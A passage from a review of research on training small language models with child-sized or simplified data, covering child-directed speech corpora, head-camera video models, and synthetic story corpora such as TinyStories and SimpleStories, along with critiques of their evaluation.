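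Speech to young children did have a specific advantage in one experiment. Models trained on CHILDES and then on Newsela finished at 80.3%, compared with 74.3% for the opposite order. When Wikipedia replaced CHILDES, the order made no significant difference. Huebner and colleagues suggest that early speech provides scaffolding for later, more complex language.

### Five kinds of text

Feng, Goodman and Frank ran a broader comparison in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024). They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models of about 125 million parameters on each of five 29-million-word corpora. The corpora were the English part of CHILDES, including the children's own utterances; TinyDialogues, which was written by GPT-4; Wikipedia; film subtitles; and a sample of the BabyLM mix.

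Besides Zorro, the evaluation included a test of word meaning. The score is the correlation between people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are and the similarity of the model's internal representations of those words. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Corpus | GPT-2: Zorro | GPT-2: word similarity | RoBERTa: Zorro | RoBERTa: word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
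| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mix | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

GPT-2 models trained on CHILDES learned grammar about as well as those trained on Wikipedia or the synthetic dialogues, but they learned word meaning much less well. About 90% of the text in CHILDES comes from conversations with children aged two to five. Its utterances average four words, so they provide little context for learning what a word means. The transcripts also contain false starts and garbled words.

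The RoBERTa results are harder to interpret. TinyDialogues leads on grammar by 16 points, but part of that lead may come from how the researchers divided the text. They fed TinyDialogues to the model one conversation at a time and cut the other corpora into fixed-length chunks. The models also lacked BabyBERTa's adjustments for small corpora.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the order of the text matters. They divided the CHILDES conversations into five age bands and trained GPT-2 on each band ten times before moving to the next. It scored 75.6% on Zorro when the bands ran from youngest to oldest, 77.6% in reverse and 76.9% in random order. Repeated runs of the same condition differed by about as much as these scores, so the order in which children hear speech gave the model no detectable benefit. This makes a general benefit from training on text in the order children encounter it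 less likely, though it doesn't directly contradict the BabyBERTa result, which came from moving between speech and simplified news.

Shuffling the utterances within each conversation had more effect. For GPT-2 trained on CHILDES, the Zorro score fell by one point and the word-similarity score fell more. TinyDialogues models were almost unaffected. An utterance such as "put it there" conveys little without the utterances around it, while sentences in TinyDialogues average 13 words and can be understood on their own.

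### Conflicting results on agreement

Zorro contains many questions, which gives an advantage to models trained on many questions. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) added CLAMS, a set of minimal pairs in several languages that tests only subject-verb agreement. They trained small GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on speech to children in English, French and German, leaving out what the children said, and on equal amounts of Wikipedia text.

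Models trained on CHILDES and models trained on Wikipedia did equally well on BLiMP. On Zorro, GPT-2 scored higher with CHILDES (76%) than with Wikipedia (69%), partly because of the questions, while RoBERTa showed almost no difference. On CLAMS, both models did better with Wikipedia in all three languages.

Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, used CLAMS too and got the opposite result. They trained BabyBERTa and RoBERTa on 2.5 million tokens of speech to children or of Wikipedia, in English, in French, or half in each. The English and French scores from both studies, in percent, were:

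| Study and model | English: CHILDES | English: Wikipedia | French: CHILDES | French: Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padovani and colleagues, GPT-2 | 60 | 71 | 64 | 80 |
| Padovani and colleagues, RoBERTa | 57 | 63 | 59 | 69 |
| Binyamin and Sulem, BabyBERTa, one language | 58.8 | 50.3 | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| Binyamin and Sulem, RoBERTa, one language | 54.4 | 52.7 | 61.8 | 53.2 |
| Binyamin and Sulem, BabyBERTa, both languages | 53.9 | 63.1 | 58.9 | 60.1 |

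The CHILDES models trained on one language scored about the same in both studies. The results differ almost entirely in the Wikipedia models, which scored near chance in one study and well above it in the other. The amount of text can't explain this, at least for French, where the corpora had 2.3 and 2.5 million tokens. Differences in model size, training and scoring are more likely causes. So the grammar advantage that Binyamin and Sulem report may come more from a failed Wikipedia run than from the quality of child-directed speech.

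Binyamin and Sulem's two-language results also suggest unstable training. Replacing half of the English Wikipedia text with French raised the English score from 50.3% to 63.1%. They propose that Wikipedia's uniform style helps grammar carry over between languages. But in their larger experiment, with 10 million tokens, the two-language Wikipedia model scored only 50.1%.

Word frequency is another possible confounder. "Daddy" appears 7,028 times in Padovani and colleagues' English CHILDES corpus and five times in their Wikipedia sample, so a test sentence about daddies favours the model trained on CHILDES, regardless of grammar. They therefore built FIT-CLAMS, a new version of CLAMS. They sorted the nouns and verbs shared by both corpora into ten frequency bands, chose words from every band, and wrote one set of sentence pairs based on word frequencies in CHILDES and another based on those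 in Wikipedia. Within each pair, only the subject changes ("the farmer arrives", "the farmers arrives"), so the test compares only the verb's probability.

GPT-2 models trained on Wikipedia scored higher than those trained on CHILDES on both test sets in every language. In English, the Wikipedia models scored 72% on the set based on CHILDES and 75% on the other, while the CHILDES models scored 63% on both. The researchers attribute the gap to repetition in CHILDES. Only about 28% of the three-word sequences in the English CHILDES corpus are distinct, compared with 68% in Wikipedia, so a model can rely more on memorised phrases and less on general rules. In support, they found that word frequency explained less of the behaviour of the more accurate models, but this relationship was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.34, p = 0.10).

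The evidence against child-directed speech is more consistent for tasks that depend on meaning. After fine-tuning, Binyamin and Sulem's English BabyBERTa scored 45.6 on SQuAD, a question-answering test, when pretrained on Wikipedia and 23.4 when pretrained on CHILDES. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, which favors the Wikipedia model. But that model also did better at judging whether one sentence implies another, scoring 61.7% against 55.7% for the CHILDES model.

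### Verbs and spoken language

Child-directed speech might still be good for learning particular things. A 2021 study argued that it is especially well suited to learning verb meanings without much grammar. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) tested this by training GPT-2 on 10 million tokens of each of four kinds of text: speech to children, adult conversation, Wikipedia, and a sample of books, periodicals and other writing from the British National Corpus.

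Their test replaces a sentence's main verb with another of similar frequency. In one pair, the model should score "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" higher than the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". Each model's test sentences came from held-out text of the same kind as its training data.

The researchers then retrained the models on text in which they had shuffled the words within each sentence. This destroys most English grammar but keeps each sentence's words together. The child-directed model's accuracy fell 13 points from 92.9%. The drop was 3.2 points larger for the British written text and 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia, but not significantly different for adult conversation. Resilience to shuffling therefore seems to be a property of spoken language in general.

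Sentence length may explain some of the difference between speech and writing, which is small compared with the 13 points that every model lost. Sentences average 20 words in the written corpora and fewer than five in speech to children, so shuffling moves words in the written corpora much further from their original neighbours. In every corpus, accuracy rose on verb meaning before it rose on agreement, and the gap was widest for child-directed speech.

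### One family at a time

All these corpora pool many households, whereas a child learns from one. Feng and colleagues (2026) used BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras worn by young children at home. Their automatic transcripts covered 20 English-speaking families and totaled 2.8 million tokens, with each family contributing between about 1,000 and 725,000. The researchers trained a model on each family, on mixtures of families and on all the families together, with five runs of each. They also removed test items containing any token that never occurs in the BabyView transcripts, so unfamiliar vocabulary was less likely to cause errors.

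These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Training text | Tokens | Zorro | Word similarity | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (mean of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.2% |
| Largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.1% |
| Sample from 2 families | 728,000 | 59.6% | 0.06 | 50.1% |
| Sample from 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6% | 0.04 | 50.3% |
| All text from 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.1% |

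Zorro scores rose from 55% with single-family corpora to 67% with the pooled corpus, but the pooled corpus is also twenty times the size of the average single-family one, so the gain may not come from mixing families. At about 730,000 tokens, mixing families made no consistent difference. Scores stayed at chance throughout on EWoK, which tests world knowledge, and on COMPS, which tests whether a model applies what is true of a category, such as dogs, to an invented member of it.

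By Frank's estimates, the average family's transcript contains as much speech as a child in a quiet home hears in about a month, and the full corpus of 20 families contains only as much as a child in a talkative home hears in a few months. The results therefore can't show that years of such speech would teach a model nothing about the world.

Feng and colleagues also trained the same models on 10 to 200 million words of TinyDialogues. Scores on all four tests, including EWoK, rose roughly logarithmically with the amount of text, so each doubling brought a similar gain. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and test, the rate of improvement differed significantly from the rate on BabyView. The researchers suggest this is because GPT-4's dialogues have richer and more varied content than talk at home. That is plausible, but the smallest TinyDialogues corpus was more than three times the size of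 the largest BabyView one, so scores on a test like EWoK may only begin to change when models are trained on more text, whatever its kind.

Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families had scores that differed by several points. The researchers looked for the cause among 175 features of the transcripts and found that scores correlated with a mixture of vocabulary patterns, sentence structure and conversational features. Some of these correlations may be due to chance, because there were 175 features and only 25 training corpora. Several of the strongest features, such as the number of words the child said, also partly measure the amount of text.

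They also compared the models with the children. Parents' checklists of the words their child could say gave an estimate of the age at which half of children say each word. If a model learns from speech much as a child does, it should best predict the words that children learn early. The paper's abstract reports such a correlation. But none of the versions' probabilities predicted the age of learning better than a count of how often each word occurs.

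### Learning from a child's camera

Transcripts omit what the child is looking at when someone says "cup", but models trained on head-camera video can use that information. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of video from one of the three children in SAYCam, an earlier collection of recordings. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with showing that a model can learn associations between words and objects from an infant's natural experience.

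Vong's model uses the same method as CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI. One network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together and dissimilar if they did not. To test a word, researchers can give the model several pictures and check which picture's list is most similar to the word's list.

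Later projects have tried to go beyond matching words to objects. *BabyVLM* (Wang, Chandra and Liu, 2025) found that models did better on its tests when trained on existing image datasets rewritten in a child-directed style than when trained on SAYCam alone. Its successor, *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used more of SAYCam and adapted ten tasks from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of developmental tests for infants and toddlers. Its model averaged 63.9%, compared with 31.8% for guessing, 74.6% for GPT-4o and 93.0% for adults.

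The scores behind that average vary widely. The model scored 96.4% on matching objects by the direction they face and beat GPT-4o at counting. But it scored only 32.4% on choosing which of four pictures matches a word, where guessing gives 25% and GPT-4o scored 93.7%. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on more than 100,000 examples of the test tasks, and it scored close to chance on two similar tasks that they left out of fine-tuning. The high scores therefore mostly show what a model can learn from labelled examples, and the vocabulary score suggests that it learned few word meanings from the children's recordings.

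Wang and colleagues also used a larger model, CLIP, and a video version of it to discard footage that did not match the speech, which left 138 of the 478 hours of video. CLIP was trained on images and captions from across the web, and infants have no such filter.

Lin and colleagues tested learning from less selected footage. They used 863 hours of BabyView video and trained both a CLIP-style model and one that writes captions. Their test asks which of two options fits a word or sentence, using words from each model's own training text, and guessing scores 50%. They ran the same designs on other material of similar size:

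| Training material | Match between words and images | CLIP-style model | Caption-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The second column measures how closely the language fits the picture. The researchers used CLIP to calculate a similarity score for every real pair of frame and utterance, then shuffled the pairs and calculated the scores again:

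match = JSD(scores of real pairs, scores of shuffled pairs)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if CLIP's scores for real and random pairs have the same distribution, and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. BabyView's JSD of 0.012 means that the scores were nearly the same for both. Parents often talk about things that the camera isn't showing. CLIP may also be worse at recognising objects in shaky home video, so the figure could understate how well the speech matches the video, although other measures gave broadly similar results.

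To check that mismatched pairs cause the poor results, Lin and colleagues shuffled some of the captions on the photographs. The CLIP-style model scored 66.5% with no captions shuffled, 65.9% with a quarter shuffled, 64.6% with half and 61.2% with three quarters. It fell to chance only when they shuffled them all. These results confirm that the match matters, but also show that a model can learn a good deal when only one pair in four is right. BabyView must either have a much smaller share of useful pairs than that or be hard to learn from for other reasons, such as cluttered images.

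Adding video did not improve the models' language either. A BERT model trained only on BabyView's text scored 72.4% on a set of grammar and meaning tests, and 71.4% with the video added. GPT-2's score fell from 58.8% to 54.6%. *The BabyVLM Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2026), which describes a workshop launching a competition in this area, still treats the efficiency gap between these models and infants as unsolved.

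### Better data or a better learner?

Children might need fewer words than language models because the speech they hear is unusually good training text, or because they learn more from each word. In 2024, Feng and colleagues concluded that their results favour the second explanation. Models usually learn no more from caregivers' speech than from subtitles or an encyclopedia, and presenting the speech in the order that children hear it does not help.

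However, these experiments all use transformers, and the value of a text depends on who is learning from it. Short, repetitive sentences may be ideal for a toddler with a limited memory but of little use to a network that processes hundreds of words at once. The results are evidence against the idea that child-directed speech helps every learner, but it could still help children. The evidence that it does is also limited. Padovani and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that the benefits are largely confined to areas such as the melody and rhythm of speech, which a transcript leaves out. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* raises the possibility that children respond to things a model cannot detect in text, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.

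Better data could therefore still explain children's advantage, if the advantage comes from everything around the words. The video experiments are the first serious test of this explanation, and so far their results are evidence against it. Lin and colleagues argue that the main fault lies in current training methods, since infants learn from input like BabyView's. But at twelve waking hours a day, a child is awake for almost 9,000 hours between the ages of 6 and 30 months. That is ten times the length of the BabyView footage, which comes from 31 different children. A model trained on recordings also can't point at a dog and hear its name, or ask for juice and get it.

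The case for a better learner rests mostly on ruling out the alternatives, because nobody has built one yet. Switching between the designs researchers have tried makes little difference at this scale. Trained on the pooled BabyView text, GPT-BERT, the strongest design from the BabyLM Challenge, scored 67.0% on Zorro, and GPT-2 scored 67.1%.

A developer who only wants a capable small model can choose a corpus without settling the dispute. Models trained on simplified news, the BabyLM mix or dialogues written by GPT-4 all did at least as well on Zorro as models trained on the same amount of transcripts, and those trained on the mix or the dialogues learned far more about word meaning.

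## TinyStories and other corpora of simple synthetic stories

The idea of having GPT-4 write training text at a young child's level goes back to *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), which introduced a corpus of very simple short stories. Eldan and Li, both at Microsoft, were studying small models rather than small corpora, and wanted to know why such models wrote so badly. At the time, models the size of GPT-2 small could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. English might be too complex for so few parameters, or the usual training text might be too broad, since a model trained on Wikipedia has to learn a language and a vast number of facts at once. Eldan and Li therefore wanted text that kept the grammar, common facts and reasoning of ordinary English but covered only a young child's world.

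### How Eldan and Li made the corpus

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. A language model that gets the same request millions of times produces very repetitive stories, even on settings that make its word choices more random. Eldan and Li forced it to vary them:

1. They collected about 1,500 basic words, meant to resemble the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives.
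2. For each story, they drew one word of each kind at random.
3. They also drew random features from a list that included dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending and a moral.
4. They asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a short story with those words and features, in language that a three-year-old would probably understand.

If the list had 500 verbs, 500 nouns and 500 adjectives, it would allow 125 million combinations. One draw produced the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and required dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote a story about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house. Thunder then shakes the house, and the roof falls on her decorations.

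Each story had to include words from a list, but only the wording of the prompt discouraged harder words. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, counted about 64,000 different words in the corpus. Many of these are probably names and inflected forms, but language models also tend to exceed this kind of limit. *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (2023) tested 750 stories that language models had written for children. The average word was easy enough, but every story contained at least one word beyond a six-year-old's vocabulary.

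### More words than a child hears

Published counts of the corpus disagree. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) and *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) both give about 2 million stories, while Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick count 4.9 million stories and 920 million tokens. The likeliest explanation is that they used different releases. The average length also varies, from 153 words in Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's count to 175 in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, by Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025). That gives a low and a high estimate of the total:

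2.0 million stories × 175 words = 350 million words

4.9 million stories × 153 words ≈ 750 million words

Both estimates exceed a child's input, at 3.5 and 7.5 times BabyLM's 100 million words. The stories are also meant for much younger children than BabyLM's total represents. Frank's figure for the most talkative homes is a million words a month, or 48 million by a child's fourth birthday, and even the low estimate is seven times that.

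Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained their models for ten epochs, or about 8 billion words counting repeats, which is eight times BabyLM's limit on exposure. Their TinyStories model was clearly less coherent after the first epoch than it later became. Neither they nor Eldan and Li trained on a child-sized portion of the stories, so their results can't show whether 100 million words would have been enough.

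### What width and depth contribute

To test their models, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, many of which broke off mid-sentence. Each model completed every opening ten times. Eldan and Li told GPT-4 that a student had written the completions and asked it to comment on them, then mark them out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.

The models differed in width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network, also called hidden size) and depth (how many layers the network has).

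| Model | Width | Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on TinyStories | 64 | 8 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Trained on TinyStories | 128 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Trained on TinyStories | 256 | 8 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Trained on TinyStories | 768 | 1 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Trained on TinyStories | 768 | 8 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
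| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 36 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

GPT-2 large has 774 million parameters, about ten times as many as the largest TinyStories model, yet it scored far lower on all three measures. The near-tie with GPT-4 on grammar should not be taken too literally, because differences of a few tenths seem to be noise. For example, going from 8 to 12 layers at width 768 lowered the grammar score from 8.6 to 8.3. The gap in creativity is too large to dismiss as noise. Grammar levelled off earlier in training than the other two scores, and consistency jumped when the width rose from 64 to 128.

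Eldan and Li concluded from two dozen further prompts that width matters more for factual recall and depth for keeping track of the context. The narrowest model, which had eight layers, got no facts right but stayed consistent with the context several times. A wider model with a single layer got some facts right, such as that tired people go to bed, but failed every context prompt. In one of these prompts, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, gives the apple to Jack and reaches into the bag again. The one-layer model has her take out the apple, while eight-layer models with 8 and 28 million parameters have her take out the carrot.

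This is likely because a simple fact is mostly an association between words, and a wider model has more parameters for storing those associations. The bag example takes several steps, because the model has to identify what was in the bag, track the apple's removal, and combine the two. Attention in a single layer can gather information from the earlier words only once, but a second layer can work on what the first one gathered.

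### Stories to order

TinyStories-Instruct is a version of the corpus in which instructions precede each story. There are four kinds, and each story comes with a random selection of them:

- words that the story must contain
- a sentence that must appear in it
- features such as dialogue or a bad ending
- a summary of the plot in a line or two

Eldan and Li built instructions for each story from the words and features in its original prompt, a random sentence from the story, and a summary written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then scored how well each model followed 50 new sets of instructions. The model with width 768 and eight layers scored 8.4, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4 itself. With two layers the score was about 8, but with one it dropped to 5.8.

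These scores also allow a stricter test of the claim about depth. A deeper model may do better just because its extra layers add parameters. However, a layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a model with twice the width and a quarter of the layers has the same number of parameters in its layers. Eldan and Li's results contain five such pairs. Each cell in the table gives the deeper model's score first and the wider model's second.

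| Deeper model | Wider model | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| width 64, 8 layers | width 128, 2 layers | 4.5 / 4.8 | 4.3 / 5.2 |
| width 128, 8 layers | width 256, 2 layers | 7.1 / 7.2 | 6.9 / 7.2 |
| width 256, 8 layers | width 512, 2 layers | 8.0 / 7.9 | 7.9 / 7.8 |
| width 512, 8 layers | width 1,024, 2 layers | 9.0 / 8.5 | 8.1 / 8.0 |
| width 512, 4 layers | width 1,024, 1 layer | 8.5 / 7.5 | 8.3 / 6.1 |

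Two wide layers do about as well as eight narrow ones, apart from a modest loss of consistency in the largest pair. The big loss comes from having only one layer. So for stories this simple, most of the benefit of depth seems to come from the second layer. (The wider model in each pair also has a larger table of token representations, which may flatter it, especially at the smallest sizes.)

Eldan and Li also tested whether a model could combine instructions in a new way. They removed every training example that had both a word list and a summary, then gave a 33-million-parameter model both at once. They report that the model followed both. The story they print uses the three required words and has a bus befriend a shiny new car, but it omits the operation to make the bus faster, which the summary also called for.

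All four kinds of instruction are ways to request a story. Following them is a much narrower skill than answering whatever a user asks, which developers usually teach through instruction tuning.

### The cat or the dog

One reasoning prompt is about Lily, who likes cats and dogs. She asks her mother for a dog, her mother refuses, and the text ends at "so instead she asked". Eldan and Li wanted to see whether a model would rule out the dog and have Lily ask for a cat.

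| Model | Completion |
|---|---|
| 1 million parameters, 8 layers | her mom |
| 2.5 million, 8 layers | her mom if she could have a dog |
| 8.3 million, 8 layers | her dad for a dog |
| 28 million, 8 layers | her dad for a cat |
| 33 million, 4 layers | her dad for a cat |
| 33 million, 2 layers | her dad for a dog and her mom said yes |
| 21 million, 1 layer | her mom again |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | her dad (who gets her a Chihuahua) |

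The answers improve with size, and only models with at least 28 million parameters and four layers answer with the cat. But the prompt is a loose test of logic. The 8.3-million-parameter model's answer is sensible, because many children who can't get a dog from one parent will ask the other. Each answer is also a single completion, produced by always choosing the most likely next token, and a slightly different wording of the prompt might have changed it.

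Other prompts show that the reasoning was inconsistent. Given a prompt in which Mary gives Jack her banana in exchange for his apple, the 28-million-parameter model writes that Jack gives her the banana. In another of its completions, a mother explains that people in France speak English.

### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4 helped write the training stories and then graded the results. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of overlap can bias a judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. For a pair of judges, the bias score measures the percentage by which each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of both judges' ratings of that student. If GPT-4o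 prefers its own student 60% of the time and Gemini prefers that student 40% of the time, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's bias is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias averaged 24% with one student model and 28% with another. It was larger for the smallest students and on subjective qualities. TinyStories models are tiny and were trained only on GPT-written text, so their scores are probably somewhat too high, especially for creativity as opposed to grammar. The size of the effect on these scores is unknown, because Li and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models to answer questions and did not test story-writing.

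The main result holds with a different judge. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick trained models on TinyStories and used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to grade the models' stories, which scored nearly as high for coherence as the corpus itself. Llama may not be a fully independent judge, though. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias relative to each other, which could mean that they have similar preferences.

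The comparison with GPT-2 is harder to defend, because GPT-2 trained on general web pages and every test prompt was the beginning of a children's story. One prompt described a talking pumpkin that was sad because it could not move, and GPT-2 XL's continuation soon turned into what reads like an interview with an American football player. This supports Eldan and Li's point that a broad corpus overwhelms a small model, but it is weak evidence of which model is more capable in general. A fairer comparison would fine-tune GPT-2 on TinyStories first.

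The small models do badly on stories unlike those they were trained on. When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave them openings from other corpora, the models' coherence fell sharply on every corpus except a close imitation of TinyStories. The researchers did not try training on a mixture of corpora, which might have helped.

### Easy for children or easy for a model

TinyStories looks like evidence that simple language is easier for a model to learn. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B write two corpora of about a billion tokens each. The first used the TinyStories method. For the second, they asked for stories suited to college graduates and replaced the children's word list with vocabulary from the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam. The first corpus scored at a seven-year-old's reading level on a standard readability formula, and the second at a fifteen-year-old's.

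Small models learned simple stories and stories written for adults equally well. One with 33 million parameters completed the adult stories about as coherently as Llama 3.1 70B, which is about 2,000 times larger. The small models also became coherent sooner on the adult stories, scoring above 85 out of 100 after one epoch. Llama models wrote the stories and judged the completions, so the scores may be inflated. Models of the same size trained on web pages from FineWeb-Edu were much less coherent, although the language in those pages is about as hard as in the adult stories.

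Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick argue that the important factor is how repetitive the text is. TinyStories contains 2.9 million different two-token sequences, compared with 7.9 million in the adult stories and 43 million in the web text. They divided the coherence of a model's output by the coherence of its training text to compare corpora of different quality. The ratio was close to 1 for the synthetic stories and much lower for the web text.

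This is good evidence against a special role for children's language, but weaker evidence that repetition is the cause. The adult stories are less repetitive than the imitation of TinyStories, yet the models learned them faster. Synthetic stories also differ from web pages in that a single model writes them all in the same format, with much less clutter. With ordinary text, simple language may even be a disadvantage. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Agrawal and Singh in which models trained on complex text such as Wikipedia outperformed those trained on simpler text such as children's books.

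### Copying and templates

A model could also write fluent stories by reproducing ones it had memorised. To check, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories off after about 40% of their length and had the models finish them. Most of the new endings shared few two-word sequences with the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences never occur in the training data. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also found many new sequences in their models' stories, though fewer than in the output of models trained on web text.

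These tests rule out copying, including copying with only the names changed. Eldan and Li concede that they can't rule out subtler copying, in which the model keeps a familiar plot and changes the details. One of their examples shows why this is hard to settle. They gave the model an opening from the training data in which Tim annoys Jen by pointing a noisy toy laser at her doll. The training story that shared the most word sequences with the model's ending was one in which Tom annoys Lila, who is playing with her doll, by blowing a noisy horn. The corpus itself therefore reuses plots, so a model that had learned only a stock of plots could produce stories that are new in their wording and still fit the corpus well.

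### SimpleStories

Finke and colleagues set out to replace TinyStories and found it repetitive. They report that 59% of its stories contain the phrase "Once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little". The corpus also has duplicates, strings of garbled characters and some graphic violence unsuitable for children. The garbled characters accounted for 6 to 10% of the strongest associations between tokens in a model trained on the corpus.

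SimpleStories, their replacement, contains about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specified a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (secret societies), a style (lyric) and a narrative device (inner monologue). To prevent identical openings, it also specified the kind of word each story should start with and that word's first letter. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of the stories. The researchers found no violent stories, which they attribute to the better alignment of newer models. At 225 words per story, the English half comes to about 450 million words, so this corpus is not child-sized either.

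The specifications also serve as labels, so researchers can pick out every story about betrayal, for example. The labels are only roughly accurate. When GPT-4o-mini tried to recover them from the finished stories, it identified the topic 49% of the time, the theme 23% and the style 15%. With dozens of options, these rates are all better than guessing, and Finke and colleagues regard them as a minimum.

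They also trained models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters. According to a GPT-based judge, these outperformed the 33-million-parameter TinyStories model on originality, coherence, grammar and overall quality, although the older model came close to the best of them on grammar. The difference in size is larger than it appears from the models' names, because "33M" excludes the table of token representations, which brings the TinyStories model to 68 million parameters.

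Much of the improvement came from the tokenizer. TinyStories-33M uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which has about 50,000 tokens. Finke and colleagues built one with 4,096, fitted to their stories and to common English prefixes and suffixes. With the same training text and model design, it raised coherence by 27 points on a 100-point scale compared with GPT-2's tokenizer. They acknowledge that they did not build a similar tokenizer for TinyStories, so it is unclear how much of the remaining advantage comes from better stories.

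A more varied corpus is useful mainly to researchers who study how models work internally. Eldan and Li found that individual parts of their smallest models often had recognisable roles. One unit, for instance, responded most strongly when a story first introduced its main character. *Self-Ablating Transformers* uses TinyStories for this kind of research, with the caveat that such simple text is unlikely to produce very intricate mechanisms.

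### Fables and other languages

Other projects have used the same method with a different subject or language. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) consists of three million moral fables, written by filling in the blanks of a template. *Regional Tiny Stories* translated the original 2 million stories into Hindi and Bengali by machine, then had language models write new stories in Indian languages under the same constraints. It also mentions an Arabic translation from 2024. Translation takes little work but keeps the original plots, so the project had a language model check 1,000 stories in each language for problems, including poor cultural fit.

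*Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) covers 17 languages of India and the surrounding region, with fewer than 10 million tokens each. These are among the few synthetic story corpora small enough to fit within the amount of language a child receives. Preliminary experiments suggest that models trained on such stories continue a story better and keep its characters more consistent than models trained only on mixed web text.

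The Manipuri stories average 15 tokens each, compared with about 475 for Nepali and 1,340 for Santali. Differences that large probably come from how the tokenizer handles each script, so the token counts are a poor measure of how much text a model would be trained on.

### The large model behind the text

The most serious objection to using TinyStories as evidence about child-scale learning is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. These models had learned from enormous corpora what hungry people do, how conversations go and which events can follow from which. When prompted, they turned some of that knowledge into millions of clear and mostly grammatical examples, which are far more explicit than everyday talk to children. On this view, a small model trained on them benefits from the large models' training data without having to process it, so its success can't show that a child's input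 is enough.

One reply is that the small model learned only from simple text, without access to the large model's parameters or probabilities. People could have written the stories instead. A hundred writers producing ten a day each would finish 2 million in about five and a half years. A network with fewer than 10 million parameters still learned to tell a coherent story from this text, which was surprising in 2023.

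The reply works as a defence of Eldan and Li's aim, which was to show how small a model can be. It is much less convincing as an argument about children's input, because it assumes that simplicity made the text so easy to learn from. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's adult stories suggest otherwise. If difficult stories are just as easy to learn from when a language model writes them to a template, then the use of a model and a template may matter more than the simple words.

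The direct test would be to train the same model on an equal amount of children's fiction by human writers. The closest comparison so far is by Feng and colleagues, who found that models learned word meaning much better from GPT-4's dialogues than from transcripts of real families. But that comparison also changes the type of text, from recorded speech to written dialogue.

Dependence on a large model matters less to someone who just wants a working product, but it does not go away. Eldan and Li suggest that a company might train a small customer-service chatbot on a large set of invented calls. The small model would cost less to run, but the company would first need a large model that could already handle such calls well to write them.

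## Teaching small-corpus models to follow instructions and converse

A customer-service chatbot has to handle requests its developers did not foresee, often over several turns. Large models can do this because they learn a good deal from the prompt and because developers train them further on examples of requests and good replies. Researchers have tried to develop both abilities in models trained on child-scale corpora, so far with little success.

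### How a model learns from its prompt

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. In the broad sense, a model predicts the later words of a text better than the earlier ones because it has more context. In the narrow sense, called few-shot learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and the model solves the next one.

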